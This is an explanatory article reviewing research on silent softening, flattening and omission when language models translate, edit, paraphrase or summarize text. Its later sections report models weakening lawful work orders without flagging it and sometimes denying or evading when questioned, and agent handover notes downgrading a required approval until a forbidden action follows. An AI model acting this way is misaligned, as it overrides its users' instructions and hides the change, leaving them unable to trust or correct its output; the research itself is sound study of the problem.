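# Silent softening and alteration of text when AI edits, translates or summarizes

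## What counts as a silent alteration

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People often ask them to rework existing writing, such as by translating a letter, fixing the grammar in an essay or summarizing a report in one page. More than a billion people use language models every week, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026).

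Editing, translating and summarizing are transformation tasks, in which the user supplies a text and wants it back in another form. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, describes separate rules for such tasks in the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. For example, a model may transform some restricted material when the user supplies it.

A silent alteration is a change to the meaning, force or content of the source text that the request did not call for and the output does not mention. The usual worry is that the text comes back milder, but it can also come back shorter or with a different slant. Whether such a change is a fault depends on what the task was supposed to produce.

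### What "faithful" means in each task

Translation has the most developed standard. Translation companies and researchers grade translations with a catalogue of error types, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Its glossary, W3C's *MQM Terminology*, defines accuracy as reflecting the meaning of the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", except for differences the job's specifications authorise. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) explains that accuracy here means correspondence between the two texts, not truth, so an accurate translation of a lie preserves the lie.

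A translation should also keep the register, the level of formality or vulgarity, but there is less agreement on how much a lapse matters. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* gives professional translators rules for marking serious errors in machine translation. Under those rules, deleting profanity is a critical error and preserving it is not an error. Excess formality is not critical, and neither is changing "I would strongly recommend" to "I would recommend". A count of critical errors under these rules will therefore miss much of the subtler weakening.

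None of this requires word-for-word translation. The list of error types from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* includes a Hungarian idiom meaning "Feeling overwhelmed?" that was mistranslated literally, as a question about whether your snow boots are full. Similarly, a faithful translation of a swear word uses a word of about the same strength.

A copy-edit should keep everything except the errors. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the professional norm as small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice. Even very small changes can alter that voice. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of models rewriting personal stories, contrasts "I can't stop crying" with "I cannot stop crying". The facts are identical, but the second narrator sounds less caught up in what is happening.

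Paraphrase is the vaguest of these tasks. It means putting the same meaning in new words, but a request to paraphrase, with no other instructions, leaves open whether to keep the register. The more natural reading is that a paraphrased insult should still be an insult, since the sentence was mainly meant to insult someone.

A summary has to leave things out, so only disproportionate loss counts against it. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) measures this by listing the distinct positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and calculating the share of each that the summary keeps. A summary that keeps 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones leans negative. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) applies a similar rule to political news. If two articles lean left, one is centrist and one leans right, a proportional summary gives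 half its coverage to the left-leaning articles and a quarter to each of the other two.

The same paper also considers a rule of equal coverage for every side, whatever the mix of sources. That may suit a news digest, but it is a poor test of fidelity, because a summary of a mostly critical text ought to be mostly critical. Proportional coverage is not quite enough either, because a single "unless" can matter more than three paragraphs of background. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, a summary can contain nothing unsupported and still lose a decision, number or condition on which the meaning depends.

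### One complaint in five versions

Suppose a customer writes in Spanish to a furniture shop. The manager can't read Spanish, so he pastes the letter into a chatbot and asks for an English translation. Here are five things he might get back.

| Version | What the manager receives |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "This is the third time you have sent me the wrong damn table. Your driver lied to me about it. I want my money back by Friday." |
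| Softened without notice | "This is the third time I have received the wrong table. There seems to have been a miscommunication with your driver. I would appreciate a refund by Friday." |
| Softened with a note | The same mild text, followed by: "Note: I have toned this down. The original swears and accuses the driver of lying." |
| Cut without notice | "This is the third time you have sent me the wrong table. I want my money back by Friday." |
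| Refused | "I can't translate this message because it contains offensive language." |

If the manager gets the faithful translation, he knows what the customer wrote and how angry she was, but he has no way to check that it is faithful. The silently softened version looks just as much like a translation. If he gets that one, he learns about the tables, the refund and the deadline, but not that the customer accused one of his employees of lying, and he has no reason to look for such an accusation.

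The translation above the note is the same, but he now knows about the accusation and can ask for a literal version, though he still lacks the customer's exact words. From a vaguer note, such as "lightly edited for tone", he would learn that something had changed but not that the customer had made an accusation.

In the cut version, every remaining sentence is translated correctly. The manager learns about the demand but not the accusation, and he doesn't know that a sentence is missing. The refusal is the least useful of the five as a translation, because he learns almost nothing about the letter from it. But he knows he hasn't read the letter, and he can find someone who speaks Spanish.

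The customer could instead be the one who is unaware of the change. If she had requested the translation herself and could not read English, she would have sent the mild letter believing that she had called the driver a liar. Authors who ask for a copy-edit can read both texts and compare them, though they may not do so.

The cut version would also pass many faithfulness checks. In research on summaries, "faithful" often means only that the source supports everything the summary says. Under the rating guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence can be consistent with its source even if it omits specific details. A grading prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allows stylistic paraphrase and states that "only factual content matters", which would probably let "I would appreciate a refund" stand in for "I want my money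 back". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the prompt of a working system that checks AI-written clinical notes. As shipped, the prompt instructed the checking model not to flag information that the note had left out. Such checks are a sensible way to catch invented facts, but a high score is weak evidence that a complaint kept its force.

### Names for the changes

Softening makes a passage less offensive, angry, explicit or critical than the source. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) measured it by checking whether a paraphrase ranked lower than the original on a four-step scale (formal or polite, informal, derogatory, taboo).

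Flattening moves both criticism and praise toward neutral. "Appalling" becomes "poor", and "superb" becomes "good". A study that looks only at hostile text can easily mistake flattening for softening, because both make hostile text milder. A scale from polite to taboo doesn't help distinguish them, because it can't show praise becoming weaker.

Omission leaves out something the task required the output to carry over. Substitution replaces a statement with a different one, as when "lied" becomes "a miscommunication". Addition puts in something the source does not contain, such as a polite thank-you at the end of the complaint. These three terms describe how a text changed, while softening and flattening describe the direction of the change, so one edit can have two labels.

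An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows several kinds of alteration at once. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The researchers gave Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the draft, an expert's comments on it and an instruction to correct only the grammar. Haiku wrote instead that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and wrote that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The expert's comments may have prompted some of these changes, but the instruction covered only grammar.

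### Error, adaptation and refusal

Taken literally, the definition of a silent alteration would include every error, so it needs a limit. A plain error is a misreading or muddle that doesn't consistently push the text in one direction. The student's essay shows how hard it can be to identify a plain error from one output. The swapped comparison looks like an error because the new sentence contradicts itself, saying that America is not ready even though the drawbacks are smaller than the benefits. The added clause about advantages looks less accidental. Errors can also make a text ruder, as in one of Specia's examples, where "a band of brothers" becomes "a band of bastards". Showing that a model softens text rather than just making errors takes many outputs and a count of changes in both directions.

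Even when changes consistently lean one way, that does not show they were intended. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of what models leave out about political figures, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) noted that intent is often impossible to assess. The definition of a silent alteration therefore does not depend on intent.

Adaptation is a change that the user asked for or would expect. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a tool for software developers' forums that finds the offensive terms in a comment, hides them from a language model and has the model propose inoffensive replacements. It also explains to the person posting what was offensive. This softening counts as adaptation because it is the tool's purpose.

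Expected changes are harder to define, though the MQM list has some clear cases. A British car manual for American drivers must swap left and right in places, and a Hungarian novel for readers in Quebec may need local pop songs in place of Hungarian ones. The list adds that the client and the translator may need to discuss and negotiate such changes, which is very different from making them unannounced. The shop manager might well prefer more polite mail, but he asked for a translation, and he can't judge a complaint if he has never seen its main charge.

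Refusal is an open statement that the model will not do all or part of the task. Noels and colleagues distinguish three forms: an error message, a stock reply repeated word for word, and a refusal the model writes for the particular request. They contrast these with "soft censorship", in which the model answers but leaves out something important. The researchers gave models an open request ("Tell me about" a named person), so they had no source text to compare the answers with and had to use what most models mentioned as the standard. In a transformation task, the source text is the standard, which makes omissions much easier to establish.

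A model can also refuse in part. If the translation had read "the wrong d--n table", the manager would have known from the dashes that the original had a swear word there, and more or less which one.

### Two questions for every study

One consideration is whether the instruction called for fidelity. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier that sorts requests to AI systems into harmful and harmless, used a strict instruction. The classifier's builders needed translated training examples in which slang stayed slang, but they found that leading models turn everything into clean, formal prose by default. Their prompt therefore requires the model to name the register of the source before translating and forbids it to formalise, complete or "improve" the text. Ferrara and colleagues used a one-line instruction to paraphrase the sentence, which didn't mention tone. Their test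 fairly shows what a model does by default, but it is weaker evidence that the model disobeys instructions.

The instructions Abdulhai and colleagues used differed in how much change they allowed. Requests for grammar corrections or minimal edits clearly call for fidelity to the original, while requests to expand an essay or generally improve it leave much more room for changes. In a separate experiment, they found nearly 70% more neutral essays among participants who used a model extensively, but those participants had the model generate much of the text, so there was often no finished source text to alter.

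A change counts as silent only if the output doesn't disclose it, for example with a note, a tracked change or a row of asterisks. Among the 70,041 paraphrases that Ferrara and colleagues collected from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, they counted 232 direct refusals, about one in 300. Any softening in the rest reached the user as an ordinary paraphrase unless the model added a remark. Even when the model discloses a change, later readers may not see the disclosure. If the manager copies the translation into an email without the note, his colleagues are no better informed than if the model had never written one.

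### How developers train a model, and what a filter is

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, which teaches it grammar, facts and every style in that text, including abusive ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this stage pre-training and the result a base model. Developers then train the base model further on selected examples. They also have people rate its outputs, and the training process rewards the kind those people prefer.

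Safety training teaches the model to avoid harmful or offensive text and to refuse some requests. Preference ratings can serve this purpose too, so safety training is often not a separate stage. Noels and colleagues also mention Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles.

All of this changes the model itself. A filter is a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks material it classes as harmful. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the product built around it, with content processing and other parts added. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that developers layer such safeguards so that one can fail without the others failing too.

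Outside observers can't always tell which layer produced an output. Noels and colleagues assume that error messages and stock replies come from filters, and that refusals written for a particular request come from training. Users also don't all encounter the same layers. Google let programmers switch off most of Gemini's filters but didn't give app users that control, so the researchers ran their questions again with the filters at their default setting. Tests run through a programming interface may not match what people see in an app.

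## Controlled experiments on paraphrasing and editing

The most direct way to test whether a model softens text is to ask it to rework offensive text and compare the result with the original. The experimenter knows the exact instruction and can repeat it thousands of times, which makes it much easier to distinguish consistent softening from chance variation. Ferrara and colleagues published an experiment of this kind on GPT-4o-mini in July 2025.

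### Paraphrasing slurs

Linguists on the team collected 599 expressions from slang dictionaries, with an emphasis on slurs against Black people, gay men, lesbians, transgender people and women. For each expression, the team downloaded up to 45 sentences from a large collection of English web pages, for a total of 23,347. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each sentence three times, producing the 70,041 paraphrases mentioned earlier.

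One of the sentences addresses a gay man with a slur and then asks, in crude language, whether a man risks getting HIV from receiving oral sex. Two of the three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the third opened with "Hey there" instead. One paraphrase kept the crude description of the sex act, and the other two softened it. All three kept the medical question, but someone who read only the paraphrases would not know that the writer had insulted anyone.

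To measure this across many sentences, the researchers recruited ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics. They drew 1,250 original sentences, spread evenly over the expressions, and picked one paraphrase of each at random. Every sentence went to two raters, who did not know whether it was an original or a paraphrase and could answer "difficult to say". The researchers ended up with ratings for 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences. The blinding was good but not perfect, because each rater's batch contained both the original and its paraphrase, and an attentive rater might have recognised some of the pairs.

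The raters used the four-step scale from formal or polite (1) through informal (2) and derogatory (3) to taboo (4). For all the originals at a given level c, the sensitivity shift is the average difference between the paraphrase's level and the original's:

Δ(c) = sum of (paraphrase level − c) ÷ number of paraphrases of level-c originals

Suppose the raters call four originals taboo (level 4) and rate their paraphrases taboo (4), informal (2), informal (2) and formal (1). The differences are 0, −2, −2 and −3, so the shift for taboo sentences is their average, −1.75. If four formal originals have paraphrases at levels 1, 1, 1 and 2, the shift for formal sentences is +0.25.

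The real results were close to these invented ones.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

The model rewrote about half of the taboo sentences (51.6%) as informal, and the averages imply that it made roughly a sixth formal or polite. It rarely made insults worse, moving only about 3% of derogatory sentences up to taboo.

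The figures in the row for informal sentences, which were casual but not offensive, imply that more than 40% of them became formal. Some of the apparent removal of offence may therefore reflect a more general tendency to write formally, which would affect a friendly text message as well as an abusive one.

The scale also ranks profanity ("taboo") one step above slurs and name-calling ("derogatory"), so a cheerful sentence with a swear word could score higher than a racist one without. An average shift of −1.7 therefore measures a loss of vulgarity at least as much as a loss of hostility.

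### How much of the shift could be noise

Ratings of this kind contain errors, and errors alone can make extreme categories seem to drift toward the middle. A sentence at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down. Raters also label some sentences taboo by mistake, and a new rating of those sentences would probably be lower.

Suppose a model paraphrases 1,000 sentences, 100 truly taboo and 900 milder, without changing how offensive any of them is. If raters get 10% of each group wrong, they will label 180 originals taboo, 90 correctly and 90 by mistake. When they rate the paraphrases, they will call only 90 of those 180 taboo, so half will seem to have softened although none did.

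Bowker's test, which Ferrara and colleagues applied, can detect this. It compares the number of pairs that moved from each category to each other category with the number that moved in the opposite direction. If raters' errors were the whole explanation, the two numbers should be about equal. In the imaginary case, another 90 pairs go the other way, from a milder original to a taboo paraphrase, because the same errors affect both sets of ratings. In the actual data, the numbers were so far from equal that chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

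This test is a good answer to the claim that the whole result is noise. It is less helpful for estimating the size of the effect, because the −1.7 combines real softening with whatever drift the errors caused. The test also covers all six pairs of categories at once, so a strong shift from informal to formal could produce the result almost by itself, even if the taboo sentences were fairly balanced. That seems unlikely given how few sentences moved up, but the test doesn't rule it out.

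The errors may well have been substantial. Ferrara and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the human ratings, and the best one matched those ratings on only 55% of sentences. Six small open language models, given no training examples, did no better than 52%. The amount of softening measured also depended on the model. The shift for taboo sentences was −0.60 by Qwen 2.5's ratings and −2.33 by Llama 3.1's. These results are a reason for caution about the many studies that use a language model as the rater.

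Another objection is that the instruction didn't specify a tone. A slur has few equally strong substitutes that aren't also slurs, so a careful human given the same instruction might also write something milder. The experiment had no human paraphrasers, so nobody knows how much milder. The researchers also didn't try a prompt that asked the model to keep the tone. Translation is a fairer test in this respect because the target language usually has its own swear words.

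All the paraphrases came from one small model released in July 2024, and all the sentences were English. The result is solid evidence that this model, when left to choose, toned down vulgar and insulting sentences more often than not, but much weaker evidence about current models.

### Passing a text along a chain

An older set of experiments, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), used more models and a stricter instruction. It borrowed a method that psychologists use to study how stories change as people retell them. A model reworked a human-written text, a fresh copy of the same model then reworked the output, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers used six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They started from 20 texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, text and task.

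The three tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, and to continue it. Only the first is a transformation task. At each step, software scored the text for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language) and for positivity, from very negative to very positive.

Toxicity fell to almost zero within a few steps. When the models were rephrasing, the spread of positive and negative texts stayed roughly as it had been at the start, while the two looser tasks changed it more and made the texts more positive on average. Rephrasing therefore seems to remove rudeness without making gloomy texts as a group less gloomy. The furniture shop complaint would lose its swearing after the first few rewrites but would still be a complaint after 50.

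To compare conditions, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain preserves the score. If s is 0, every text ends with the same score, whatever its initial score. They defined the strength of the pull as 1 − s and its target as I ÷ (1 − s), the score at which the line predicts no further change. For example, if I is 0.01 and s is 0.1 (invented values), a text with a toxicity of 0.9 ends the chain at 0.10. A second chain of 50 steps would take it to 0.02, close to the target of 0.011.

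The pull was stronger for toxicity than for positivity, reading difficulty or length. It was weakest when models rephrased a text and strongest when they continued one, so a tighter instruction helped. GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama 3 changed texts less than GPT-3.5 or the smaller Llama 3 did. Some differences emerged only over time. On the inspiration task, Mistral's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step, but by the ninth step the Llama texts were much less toxic.

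The chains exaggerate the effect of a single paraphrase, partly by design, to make a small bias visible. Similar chains can also occur in practice. For example, models might translate a customer's complaint, summarize it, and then turn the summary into a tidy email to head office.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested a similar problem with AI agents that pass work to one another. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as handling a document that nobody may send out until the security team approves it. One agent correctly identified the missing approval, another wrote a handover note, and a third had to act on the note without seeing the full policy. In one illustrative case, the second agent still mentioned the approval but described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

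The requirement always stayed intact when the researchers passed it on directly. A light summary weakened or lost it in 25% of cases, and an ordinary handover note did so every time. After the ordinary notes, the third agent chose the forbidden action 54.2% of the time. The count is strict, since a note could fail just by leaving out an essential detail such as the permitted alternative. Some conditions also nudged the writer, for example by repeatedly describing the risk as low. Still, the requirement lost force in text that contained nothing rude, emotional or political, so a weakened "must" does not necessarily mean that a model found it objectionable.

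### Essays written with a model's help

In March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues studied argumentative essays rather than single sentences. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through a research website and asked them to write on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly assigned participants to a control group of 45 who wrote alone or a group of 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini in a chat window however they liked.

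In the group with access to the model, 28 people had it generate less than 40% of their text, 12 refused to have it generate any, and the rest relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the control group.

That figure is a relative increase, not the share of opinionated essays that the model made neutral. If 20 in 100 essays in the control group had been neutral, a 68.9% rise would mean about 34 in 100 among the heavy users.

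The bigger problem is that participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% comes from comparing only the heavy users with the control group. The researchers fixed the categories before they analysed the results, which protects against picking a convenient cut-off afterwards but not against self-selection.

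People who used the model lightly wrote essays much like those of the control group. This might mean that light use is harmless, or that people who use a model lightly already know what they want to say.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with them. So they noticed at least some of the loss of voice, though we can't tell from these ratings whether they noticed a change in their position.

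### Editing finished essays

For editing, the researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. This design is much better for the purpose because every essay has a fixed source text, nobody chooses how much AI to use, and the student's own revision shows what a human did with the same comments.

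Three small commercial models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, revised the same drafts. When told simply to revise the essay, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. The students' revisions changed the share of each word class by less than about 5%. A large drop in pronouns usually means that the text has lost "I" and "we" and the personal experience that came with them. One student had joked that self-driving cars sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini, told to expand the essay, replaced the joke with a phrase about "futuristic fiction" and "a tangible reality".

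The researchers counted words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions. After general revisions, positive words were 37–54% more common and negative words were 24–38% more common. Of the findings, this is the hardest to explain as simple softening. If the models were just removing unpleasantness, negative words should have declined, and if they were flattening the essays, both kinds should have.

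Part of the rise may come from how the words are counted. Removing pronouns and words like "the" raises the share of every other kind of word, including emotional ones. Suppose these words make up 20 in every 100 and half of them disappear. The text now has 90 words instead of 100, so the share of emotional words rises by about 11% even though nobody added any. This effect is too small to explain the whole increase.

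Counting words also doesn't measure how strong they are. "Appalling" and "poor" each count as one negative word, so an edit could weaken every criticism in an essay and still leave it with more negative words than before. The result is evidence against models deleting negativity wholesale, but it can't rule out a loss of intensity.

An edit could also make an argument more one-sided. One student's draft listed points for and against self-driving cars, acknowledged that both sides had valid arguments and concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5-mini's general revision kept the arguments in favour but reduced the opposing case to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the models pushed essays in general toward supporting the cars. Their evidence is a set of examples and the common direction in which the texts moved on their measure of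 meaning. This is suggestive, but weaker than a count of how many of the 86 conclusions changed.

### "Minimal" and "grammar" edits

The general prompt allowed the models to change a lot, so the results for narrower requests matter more. The paper describes one set as "minimal edits" that make only necessary corrections, and reports that these too cut pronouns by 31–56% and raised adjectives by 40–87%. However, the prompt in the appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which asks for a full rewrite at the same length. A model could replace most of the sentences and still follow that prompt, so these results don't show that models exceed a request for minimal edits.

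The models seem not to have interpreted the "minimal" instruction as a request for light edits. On a scale of how much vocabulary changes between two texts, where higher means more replacement, the students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476 on general revisions, and all three models averaged at least 0.57 on the supposedly minimal ones. The "minimal" results are therefore not evidence that models ignore requests for light edits.

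The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is a better test. It doesn't include the word "only", but it is clear enough. In the main results, however, each model also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Haiku had these comments when it reversed the student's comparison.

The appendix includes runs without the comments, and the results differ greatly. The researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with texts of similar meaning close together, and measured the distance between the original and edited versions of the essay.

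| Grammar edits by | Shift without the expert's comments | Shift with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

Without the comments, Haiku's shift was 0.010, so the comments roughly tripled it, and a plain request to fix the grammar changed the essays' meaning very little. A second program for measuring meaning, which uses a different scale, gave shifts of about 0.04 and 0.05 for grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5-mini, and between 0.24 and 0.35 when the same two models had the "minimal" prompt. The word counts are consistent with this, since grammar edits without the comments reduced word classes such as pronouns by about a tenth at most.

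This considerably weakens the paper's most striking claim, that models change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. They did so when they were also given a page of suggestions for improving the content, but without those suggestions they mostly just copy-edited.

However, a measure of overall meaning is bad at detecting small changes that matter. A reversed comparison like Haiku's would barely change the score, because it alters only a few words and keeps the topic. A low average shift shows that the models did not rewrite the essays, but only a sentence-by-sentence check could show that they left every "not" and "perhaps" in place.

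The comments had the opposite effect with the broader prompts. General and "minimal" revisions changed the emotional vocabulary less when the models had the expert's comments. This may be because comments limit what the model changes in an open-ended task but give it more to change in a narrow one. Anyone who wants a light edit is better off leaving a reviewer's notes out of the request.

### Damage to material that nobody finds sensitive

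Showing that a model dropped a sentence from a letter because the letter was angry requires a comparison with how often models drop sentences from letters that aren't angry. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides something close to this comparison. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, accounting ledgers, subtitles, sheet music and computer code.

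The method relies on edits that a second edit can undo. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session is then told to merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any change to its content is damage. The researchers repeated this round trip ten times in a row, for 20 edits in total. They wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document so that harmless changes would not count. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

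Across 19 models, documents lost half their score on average. Three of the best models of early 2026 lost about 25% on average, with Gemini 3.1 Pro finishing at 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.1% and GPT-5.4 at 71.5%. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models handled it almost without loss.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each caused a loss of at least ten percentage points, rather than from gradual decline. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs completed all 20 edits without a loss that large. The weaker models mostly deleted material, while the damage from the strongest ones was mostly errors in the material that remained. Those errors are harder to catch because the document comes back at about the right length.

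The researchers meant this as a stress test. Each model was also given several irrelevant documents, and no human checked its work between edits. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that commercial products can add checks and specialised tools that reduce such losses. The models did slightly worse when given basic tools for handling files and running code, but the researchers described that set-up as simplified and not representative of a well-built product.

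The numbers are much less alarming for one edit. After a single round trip, which is two edits, the three leading models still scored between 94% and 97%, but GPT-4o, a larger relative of the model that Ferrara and colleagues tested, had already fallen to 45.6%. These were difficult restructuring jobs, and a one-sentence paraphrase is far easier, so the figures don't carry over directly. But they suggest that models of 2024 damaged a lot of text for reasons unrelated to whether it was offensive.

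An omission alone therefore doesn't prove softening, because a model may drop an accusation for the same reasons it drops harmless sentences. This doubt applies less to the slur experiment, where the changes went overwhelmingly in one direction. A more convincing test would put hostile and harmless sentences of similar difficulty in the same document and count how many of each were lost, but none of these experiments did that.

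Laban and colleagues also tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, on the same documents. These accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. This is another reason to be careful with overall measures of meaning like the ones in the essay study.

### Results for newer models

These experiments have become outdated quickly. Scores on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, models 16 months apart. No one seems to have published repeats of the slur, telephone-game, essay or DELEGATE-52 experiments on models from late 2026, so the old percentages may no longer hold. Fewer accidental changes would not necessarily mean less softening, since a more capable model may be better at rewriting a passage smoothly.

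The closest recent evidence comes from business writing. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2 December 2026) tested 15 models on the same 145 lawful, clearly worded work orders, such as drafting payment terms that two companies had already negotiated. It measured how often a model weakened or altered what the order asked for without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, although Gemini 4 Neon (13.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (12.4%) were well above that.

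Most of these tasks involved writing something new, often with no source text to preserve, so the results aren't directly comparable with the others. They show that silent weakening still occurs in the most capable models and varies enormously between developers, so a finding about one company's model is a poor guide to another's. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also found differences between models. It tested somewhat older models on source texts they tended to oppose, and DeepSeek-V3 was more faithful than Claude or GPT-4o.

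In legal work, the two Claude models overrode 70.8% of the orders, while the other models overrode 19.9%. The gap was also wide in personnel and healthcare tasks. A cautious adviser might well object to an instruction in these fields, but the fault AlShikh measured was making the change without mentioning the objection.

He also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides, over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of these conversations, Claude admitted that it had put its own judgment ahead of the order. In another 20.0%, it avoided the question, denied making the change or held on to its caveats. A user who suspects a change can therefore often get confirmation by asking, but a model's explanation for the change is weak evidence of the real cause.

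## Line-by-line comparisons of AI and human translations

Softening by a model is harder to justify in a translation than in a paraphrase. Researchers usually test translations by listing the offensive or taboo expressions in a source text, putting each one next to its translation, and sorting the translations into categories. One common scheme has four categories. In the furniture shop complaint, a translator could render "the wrong damn table" with an equally strong word (taboo to taboo), as "the wrong darned table" (euphemism), as "completely the wrong table" (taboo to non-taboo), or without the swear word (deletion). The last three make the complaint milder.

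The method shows exactly where a text lost force, and anyone who reads both languages can check the result. But because the list contains only offensive expressions, the method can't distinguish softening from flattening or general carelessness.

Many of these studies also compare the machine's version with a published human translation. Human translators soften things too, so their version is not necessarily the right answer.

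### An Egyptian novel in English

*Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* compares Sherif Hetata's 1983 English translation of *Woman at Point Zero*, by the Egyptian feminist Nawal El Saadawi, with new translations by the two chatbots. The book is full of sexual violence and contempt for women, and its harshness is deliberate.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of its sample. The abstract gives 20 expressions and the introduction gives 50. According to the methods section, the researchers collected 50 but scored "all 20", which an appendix lists. The results section describes the scores as covering a complete set of 50. The most likely explanation is that they collected 50 and scored 20, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

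The scoring used the MQM error types and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. Hetata's human translation scored 99.78%, ChatGPT 98.97% and DeepSeek 98.12%. The scores are within two percentage points of each other, but ChatGPT's shortfall from 100% was nearly five times Hetata's, and DeepSeek's was more than eight times Hetata's.

The researchers concluded that the chatbots tend to neutralise or weaken the novel's language, but their eight worked examples give this only limited support. The clearest case is a violent scene in which someone insults a woman. Hetata wrote "slut, bitch", while DeepSeek wrote "You wretched woman", which sounds almost like pity. ChatGPT's literal translation also weakened the insult.

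However, the Arabic quoted in the paper means roughly "you woman, you daughter of the...", with a contemptuous word for "woman", and breaks off before the worst part. Hetata supplied an ending that the quoted Arabic leaves to the reader. His version probably has the right effect on an English reader, but ChatGPT's literal one is arguably closer to the text.

In another example, the human translator softened the text. The narrator describes her breasts showing through her clothes "without a bra". Hetata left out that detail, but both chatbots kept it.

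Most of the chatbots' other errors in these examples are unrelated to prudishness. ChatGPT invented a moment in which a man catches the narrator's lips with his teeth. DeepSeek turned a pocketknife into a dagger and a nipple into "In his dream: a dark, circular breast". The Arabic words for "nipple" and "his dream" look almost identical, so DeepSeek probably misread the text. Across the eight examples, the researchers found nine faulty renderings by the chatbots, and only the two versions of the insult were clearly softer than Hetata's.

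### Film subtitles in Arabic and Indonesian

*Veed.AI Arabic subtitling of English taboo expressions* (Al-Darabee and Farghal, 2025) examined how Veed.AI, an automatic subtitling tool, translated the constant swearing in *The Wolf of Wall Street* into Arabic. The tool toned down or omitted terms about sex and excrement, and translated religious ones literally or omitted them. It also spelled out some sexual terms in Arabic letters without translating them, which would make those lines less offensive to viewers only because they make no sense.

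In a companion study on the same film, *Netflix versus Google Translate*, Al-Darabee, Farghal and Haider (2025) classified human and machine translations of 110 scatological expressions into Arabic.

| Treatment | Netflix subtitles | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Understatement | 58.18% | 90.91% |
| Explicitation (stating the meaning outright) | 27.27% | none reported |
| Omission | 14.55% | 6.36% |

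The researchers describe all three of Netflix's procedures as ways of toning down or removing offensive language, and the three add up to 100%. On that reading, the professional subtitlers softened or cut all 110 expressions. Google Translate softened or cut about 97% of them. It relied on understatement much more than Netflix did, mostly using a milder word where the subtitlers sometimes cut the expression entirely, so its version was arguably closer to the original.

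The 110 items also represent fewer than 110 separate decisions, because an English film has only a few common words for excrement. If a system always translates "bullshit" the same way, the researchers count that one choice many times.

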